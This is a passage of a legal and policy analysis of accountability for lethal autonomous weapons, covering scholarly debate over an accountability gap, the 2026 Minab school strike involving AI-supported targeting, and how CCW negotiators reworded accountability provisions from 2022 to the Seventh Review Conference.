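Human Rights Watch based its argument for an accountability gap mainly on unforeseeable failures. In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Docherty accepted that someone who deliberately used such a weapon to commit a war crime could be convicted, but thought the more likely problem was a weapon unexpectedly doing something unlawful. In that case, Docherty argued, no human would have chosen the target, and the commander could not have known what would happen and could not be at fault for failing to punish a machine, since machines cannot be punished. Suing the manufacturer would also be difficult, because US law generally gives defence contractors immunity and foreign victims could rarely afford the case. Docherty proposed prohibiting weapons that operate outside human control.

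Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes the same argument in terms of the right to a remedy, which obliges states to prosecute serious violations and provide reparations. It adds that an operator may be unable to understand a system whose AI reaches its results through a "black box" process.

In this hypothetical case, Human Rights Watch is right about individuals, because the operator, the commander and the developer all did their jobs properly and convicting any of them would be unjust. *Warfare* (2026) likewise finds the argument most effective where a machine acts unpredictably and it seems unfair to blame the person who made the original decision for the result.

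The state may also avoid responsibility. It is responsible only for a breach of international law, and the United States does not regard an accidental malfunction as a violation in itself. Boulanin and Bo report a debate over how deliberate a violation of the rule of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, must be before the state is responsible. The driver's family could therefore have no legal claim to reparation even if the strike was attributable to the state.

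Miller answers that this is not unique to autonomous weapons. A satellite-guided bomb can also miss because of an unexpected guidance error, usually without anyone violating the law. Miller adds that a failure is unforeseeable only the first time. The commander must then have the failure investigated and reconsider how far to trust the weapon, and could be criminally liable for continuing to use it as if nothing had happened.

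This is a good answer for a fault that recurs, but it is weaker for recognition software, which can fail in many unrelated ways. After the truck, the next mistake might involve an ambulance in snow, and that could be unforeseeable too. Miller's threat of criminal liability also relies on command responsibility, which Spadaro says requires a crime by a subordinate. Military discipline is therefore a safer basis for enforcing the duty to investigate. Miller accepts that investigators must be able to find out why the AI acted as it did. If they can't, commanders would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

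### Whether the weapon creates the gap

A soldier who destroys a truck in the honest belief that it is a tank usually commits no war crime. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, therefore argues that an accountability gap from autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. He expects these weapons to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

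Bo accepts that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, partly because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and partly because human and machine errors cause one another, as the truck example shows. The software misread the vehicle, but in one version a person had also chosen to launch in dust, and in another an official had left the warning in a file, so calling the strike a machine error would hide the human decision in either case.

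Bo also worries about blaming the wrong person. In some aviation cases, responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. When Bo wrote in May 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems, so nobody knew whether courts would treat commanders the same way.

Bo's worry resembles one that Richard Moyes of Article 36 raised about principle (d), that commanders could be accountable without being reasonably responsible. Moyes's argument that any gap lies in human management fits the missing dust figure well. It fits the unforeseeable fault only if the management failure was authorising a munition to search 25 square kilometres unsupervised. Moyes would probably accept this, since he also considers giving a system too much freedom a management problem. The criticism would then fall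 on whoever approved that way of using the weapon, and the commander might simply have followed approved practice.

Moyes also expects attitudes to shift as armed forces adopt these weapons. They may grow used to a weaker link between accountability and responsibility, until both are spread across so many people that no one bears either. A scheme like the one Boulanin and Bo propose would guard against this only if it gave people real authority along with their duties.

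The ethicist Esther Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* (2023), would go further and assign accountability where its ordinary forms fail. Reed discusses three such forms: individuals answering for their own acts, professionals and states justifying their conduct to investigators or courts, and governments making and maintaining the rules. If these fail, Reed argues, the violation should be "imputed" to a person or institution that can be deemed culpable, even one that did not carry out the act. The law already does something similar when it holds a company liable for a workplace accident it did not take reasonable care to prevent.

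Reed does not specify a mechanism and admits that a credible one would be hard to achieve. Whether imputation is fair depends on its consequences. Imprisoning a commander for an unforeseeable fault would be unfair, but requiring the state to compensate the driver's family would not. Crootof's proposal for "war torts" also relies on state rather than individual responsibility. State responsibility could give the family a remedy without finding an individual culpable, but it would put little personal pressure on the people who approve and use the weapon.

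### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. The strike involved AI-supported targeting, but nobody has established that it involved LAWS. A UN fact-finding mission reported that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a death toll of 168.

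The role of AI is disputed. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the US company Palantir, then included it among its recommended targets, and some staff at US Central Command trusted the recommendations too much. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

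US officials described a failure much like the missing dust figure. By 2019, intelligence analysts had noticed that the site's use had changed, but they recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report relaying American coverage. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

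In its published report, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* in Gulf News. The article describes the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes quotes the mission as calling it an attack on a civilian object. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the US government rejected it.

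The Pentagon's investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the results until after the midterm elections. By 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published its findings nor announced a release date, according to EconoTimes.

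## How the wording moved into draft rules, 2022 to 2026

Principle (d) does not state who must ensure accountability. Governments began to specify this in 2022, and they changed the principle's wording as they reused it.

According to a passage of the GGE's 2022 report reproduced in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, "every internationally wrongful act of a State" entails that state's international responsibility, including acts that may involve weapons based on these technologies. This is the ordinary law of state responsibility, and it does not determine which commander or official should answer for a strike.

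In 2023, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored joint draft articles on autonomous weapons, and Article 6 covered accountability. Australia, the UK and the US had argued in 2020 that existing law was sufficient. Because the sponsors presented the draft as a set of measures based on existing IHL, these three could turn Principle (d) into an article without giving up that position.

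The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in the same year, outside the CCW. The declaration says military use of AI "needs to be accountable", including through use during military operations "within a responsible human chain of command and control". This wording covers much more than weapons. It includes software that recommends targets to human planners, as in the Minab case, even if the missile then fired has no autonomy. But "needs to be" is weaker than Principle (d)'s "must be ensured", the sentence does not refer to any body of law, and the declaration does not legally bind the states that endorse it.

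### Box V of the rolling text

In 2023 the High Contracting Parties told the GGE to formulate by consensus a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or a political document. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a rolling text in 2024 and kept revising it. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Chair describes this work to a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The UN produces such transcripts by automatic speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so they are better evidence of a delegation's position than of its exact words.

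The version of 18 December 2025 had five boxes, and Box V dealt with accountability. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the Chair had merged the second paragraph of Box V with two earlier ones to remove redundancies. The merged paragraph is the closest successor to principle (d).

| | Principle (d), 2019 | Political Declaration, 2023 | Box V, paragraph 2, December 2025 |
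|---|---|---|---|
| Who must ensure accountability | Not stated | Not stated | States |
| Who must be accountable | Not stated | Not stated | Individuals |
| For what | Developing, deploying and using any emerging weapons system | Military use of AI | Means or methods of warfare involving the use of LAWS |
| Under which law | Applicable international law | Not stated in the sentence | States' obligations under IHL |
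| Named means | Responsible chain of human command and control | Responsible human chain of command and control | Responsible chain of human command and control |

The new paragraph is clearer than the principle about who has this duty. It begins "States must ensure individual accountability", so a government would have to hold a person accountable, and could not merely accept responsibility as a state and pay compensation. But the duty extends only as far as the state's obligations under IHL, and IHL does not oblige a state to punish someone who broke no rule. If a munition destroys a civilian truck through a fault nobody could have foreseen, the paragraph probably requires nothing of anyone.

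It is also narrower than principle (d) in two ways. It refers to IHL instead of "applicable international law", which removes the opening for human rights law that some delegations had fought to keep. It covers only LAWS instead of "any emerging weapons system", although the provisional definition of LAWS is fairly broad. Under the GGE on LAWS text, a system can still meet the definition if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, so a munition programmed to look for tanks would not be excluded for that reason.

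The largest loss is accountability for development, which comes first in Principle (d). The new paragraph applies to use. Other parts of the December text partly make up for this. Under the first paragraph of Box V, states, parties to armed conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable for "their decisions with regard to LAWS", and this "should be considered" across the weapon's life cycle. That would include a decision to release recognition software known to perform poorly in dust. The fourth paragraph requires states to prevent and suppress violations by persons, or on territory, under their jurisdiction. That could cover a contractor's engineers, but only if their actions violated international law.

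The third paragraph of Box V lists practical measures to promote accountability and reduce the risk of unintended engagements. States should provide:

- human–machine interfaces that people can understand;
- guidance and instructions for personnel, such as policies, doctrine and procedures, consistent with IHL;
- training in that guidance and in what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in the expected circumstances.

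In the invented strike on the truck, an interface might have warned the operator that the munition made far more mistakes in dust. Written procedures might have forbidden a launch in those conditions, and training would have told the unit about the 15% error rate, which only the procurement office knew. Each measure also helps an investigator afterwards. An operator who ignored a clear warning would have to explain why, and if there was no warning, the investigator would turn to whoever approved the interface. The measures on procedures and training closely match practices that the United States listed under principle (d) in 2020. All three measures are recommendations, since the paragraph uses "should" where the paragraphs around it use "must".

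The fifth paragraph requires states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may involve violations of IHL. Neither principle (d) nor the declaration's sentence on accountability mentions investigation. However, "internal" means a military could investigate itself, and the paragraph does not require it to publish its findings or share them with the victims' families.

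### The debate in March 2026

The GGE discussed Box V during its first reading of the text, in the session of 2 to 6 March. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the rule that accountability cannot pass to machines. It also welcomed the practical measures, because they help users understand their weapons. The campaign had reservations about the phrase "chain of human command and control". It said that chains of command "will and must always be human", and that including the word "human" could suggest that a chain of command can be non-human.

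Its main point was that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon. This places a condition on Box V rather than rejecting it, and is close to Brazil's argument in 2020. If the condition is right, the value of Box V depends on what control the rest of the text requires, and delegations disagreed most about that.

The United States rejected the term "human control" that week and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations thought this too weak to protect civilians. The US phrase would also affect accountability, because investigators would focus more on whether the commander had been honest and careful than on whether anyone could have limited or stopped the attack.

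Box V seems to have been less disputed. Midway through the week, the Chair circulated revisions to Boxes I, II and III only, and the group spent the remaining sessions on the definition of LAWS and on Box III, which contained the prohibitions and the rules on human control. When the session began, over 40 states supported negotiations based on the rolling text. By the end, more than 70 did, after a group of African states and others joined.

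### The chain of command as a form of control

The chain of command also appeared in Box III of the December text, which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures through which states should ensure it. The first was to operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command and control, which included having a human assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. This measure was meant to ensure that someone considers the law before a strike, whereas the chain of command in Box V helps to establish who is accountable afterwards.

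The Chair removed the boxes in June and put the text into a draft final report in July, where human judgement and control became paragraph 36. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps to develop IHL, urged states to keep the paragraph and all four of its specific measures. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes these as practical guidance on how humans exercise judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, lists what they covered:

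- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations;
- limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements;
- assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

In August the Chair suggested spreading this material over several paragraphs and changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The new order mattered to delegations because "human" no longer clearly applied to "control". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the automatic transcript of the September session, Israel supported the change, arguing that the old phrase implied a human must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In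 Israel's view, humans can also exercise judgement when they design the system, plan the mission and decide to activate the weapon.

The United Kingdom also preferred the new order, for a reason closer to principle (d). It said the phrase better reflected how states control their armed forces and the capabilities those forces use, and that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls needed to comply with IHL. On this view, the command structure is itself a form of control. Greece referred to the chain of command more directly, calling for human judgement and control exercised under an appropriate human chain of command. It preferred the original wording but could accept the Chair's. Canada could also accept the Chair's wording, provided the paragraph kept the role of humans in deciding how much control was necessary.

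Panama defended human control because it helps determine who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon violates IHL. Bangladesh worried that the words "directly or indirectly", which the Chair had attached to control, could reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural. Singapore worried that an Irish proposal could require too much human involvement, because humans would have to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore cited air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

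These objections were to language that might require a person to supervise the weapon after launch, not to the chain of command itself. The states most wary of human control had relied on military command for years and had little reason to oppose it.

A less conspicuous dispute, over whether states must adopt all the listed measures, may matter more for accountability. Canada said the measures were not cumulative obligations, since states had to respond to their own circumstances. The ICRC said all of them were necessary for autonomous weapons, even if the details varied from case to case. On Canada's reading, a state could point to a responsible chain of command and do little to limit where and for how long a weapon operates or to provide a means of deactivating it. The chain of command would then count both as the human control and as the accountability that human control is supposed to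 make possible, and the condition set by Stop Killer Robots would add nothing. The ICRC's reading avoids this because it would also require limits that a commander could actually set.

### Accountability in the September report

Delegations turned to the accountability paragraphs on about 2 September. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine pointed out that the draft required individual accountability "for the means and methods" of warfare, when people answer for what they do with weapons, and proposed "for the use of means and methods of warfare" instead. Ukraine also considered adding development and acquisition, which would have restored "developing" from principle (d), but thought this unnecessary because the paragraph on legal reviews already covered those stages. That reasoning is only partly convincing, because a legal review assesses whether a weapon would be lawful to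 use and does not establish who answers for a flaw in its design.

Peru said it was particularly important to keep the requirement for a responsible chain of command and control, which it linked to the paragraphs on human judgement. It would also have accepted "effective mechanisms" of investigation without the word "internal", leaving room for outside scrutiny. Ukraine argued that the duties to suppress violations and to investigate did not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Mozambique wanted each state to decide how to set up its own mechanisms.

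The draft required LAWS to be traceable. The United Kingdom said that "traceability" in AI generally means the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Boulanin and Bo had used the word to mean, roughly, the ability to follow a strike back to the person who decided on it, and the draft could be read that way too. Records of the kind the UK described could show why a munition mistook a truck for a tank, but investigators would need a separate record of orders to show who had accepted the risk of that mistake.

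On 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft without the paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. Under the December version of that paragraph, states were to refrain from all four. The deletion removed one of the few rules in the text that applied well before anyone used a weapon. Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the deletion, according to the United Nations transcript. Peru said the draft's major achievements included its recognition that accountability cannot pass to machines and that LAWS should operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.

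The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Chair told the preparatory meeting this the following week, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) confirms it. The agreed elements include measures on responsibility and accountability, so principle (d)'s main idea survived three years of drafting. The final sentence may differ from the December wording, however. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought many last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

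Governments interpreted even the agreed wording differently. In a statement on the final report, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct human control, according to the United Nations transcript. It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Russia also welcomed the report, but maintained that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control.

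### The Seventh Review Conference

The report made two recommendations to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The first was to consider and endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same reservation that had accompanied the guiding principles in 2019. The second was to decide by consensus how the group should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol based on the agreed elements, and warned that another round of deliberation would not settle the remaining disputes.

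By midweek, a majority of the treaty's 128 parties wanted binding rules, as the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* indicates. But the conference worked by consensus, and the United States was among those that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The talks ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November with a minimal result, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

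The parties agreed instead that the group would go on to draft an instrument. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the group will work on the text until 2028 and will itself recommend whether it should be legally binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Both assessments are fair, because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself, but no state has committed itself to a treaty.

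States have therefore agreed to the principle's wording politically, but it is not legally binding. To make it binding through the CCW, the group would have to agree by consensus to keep the accountability language in its draft and to recommend giving it legal force. The parties would then have to adopt a protocol, which would bind only the states that chose to join. The United States or Russia could stop the process at any point before adoption. A large group of states could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. But Russia has called moving the subject to another forum counterproductive, and the countries most opposed to new rules would probably stay out.

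If the parties adopted a protocol with the December wording, the duty to operate weapons within a chain of command would change little for forces that already have one. The duty to investigate incidents would matter more, because other governments could accuse a state of breaching the protocol if it failed to investigate a strike. If the same wording were in a political document, they could criticize the state but not accuse it of breaching a treaty obligation.
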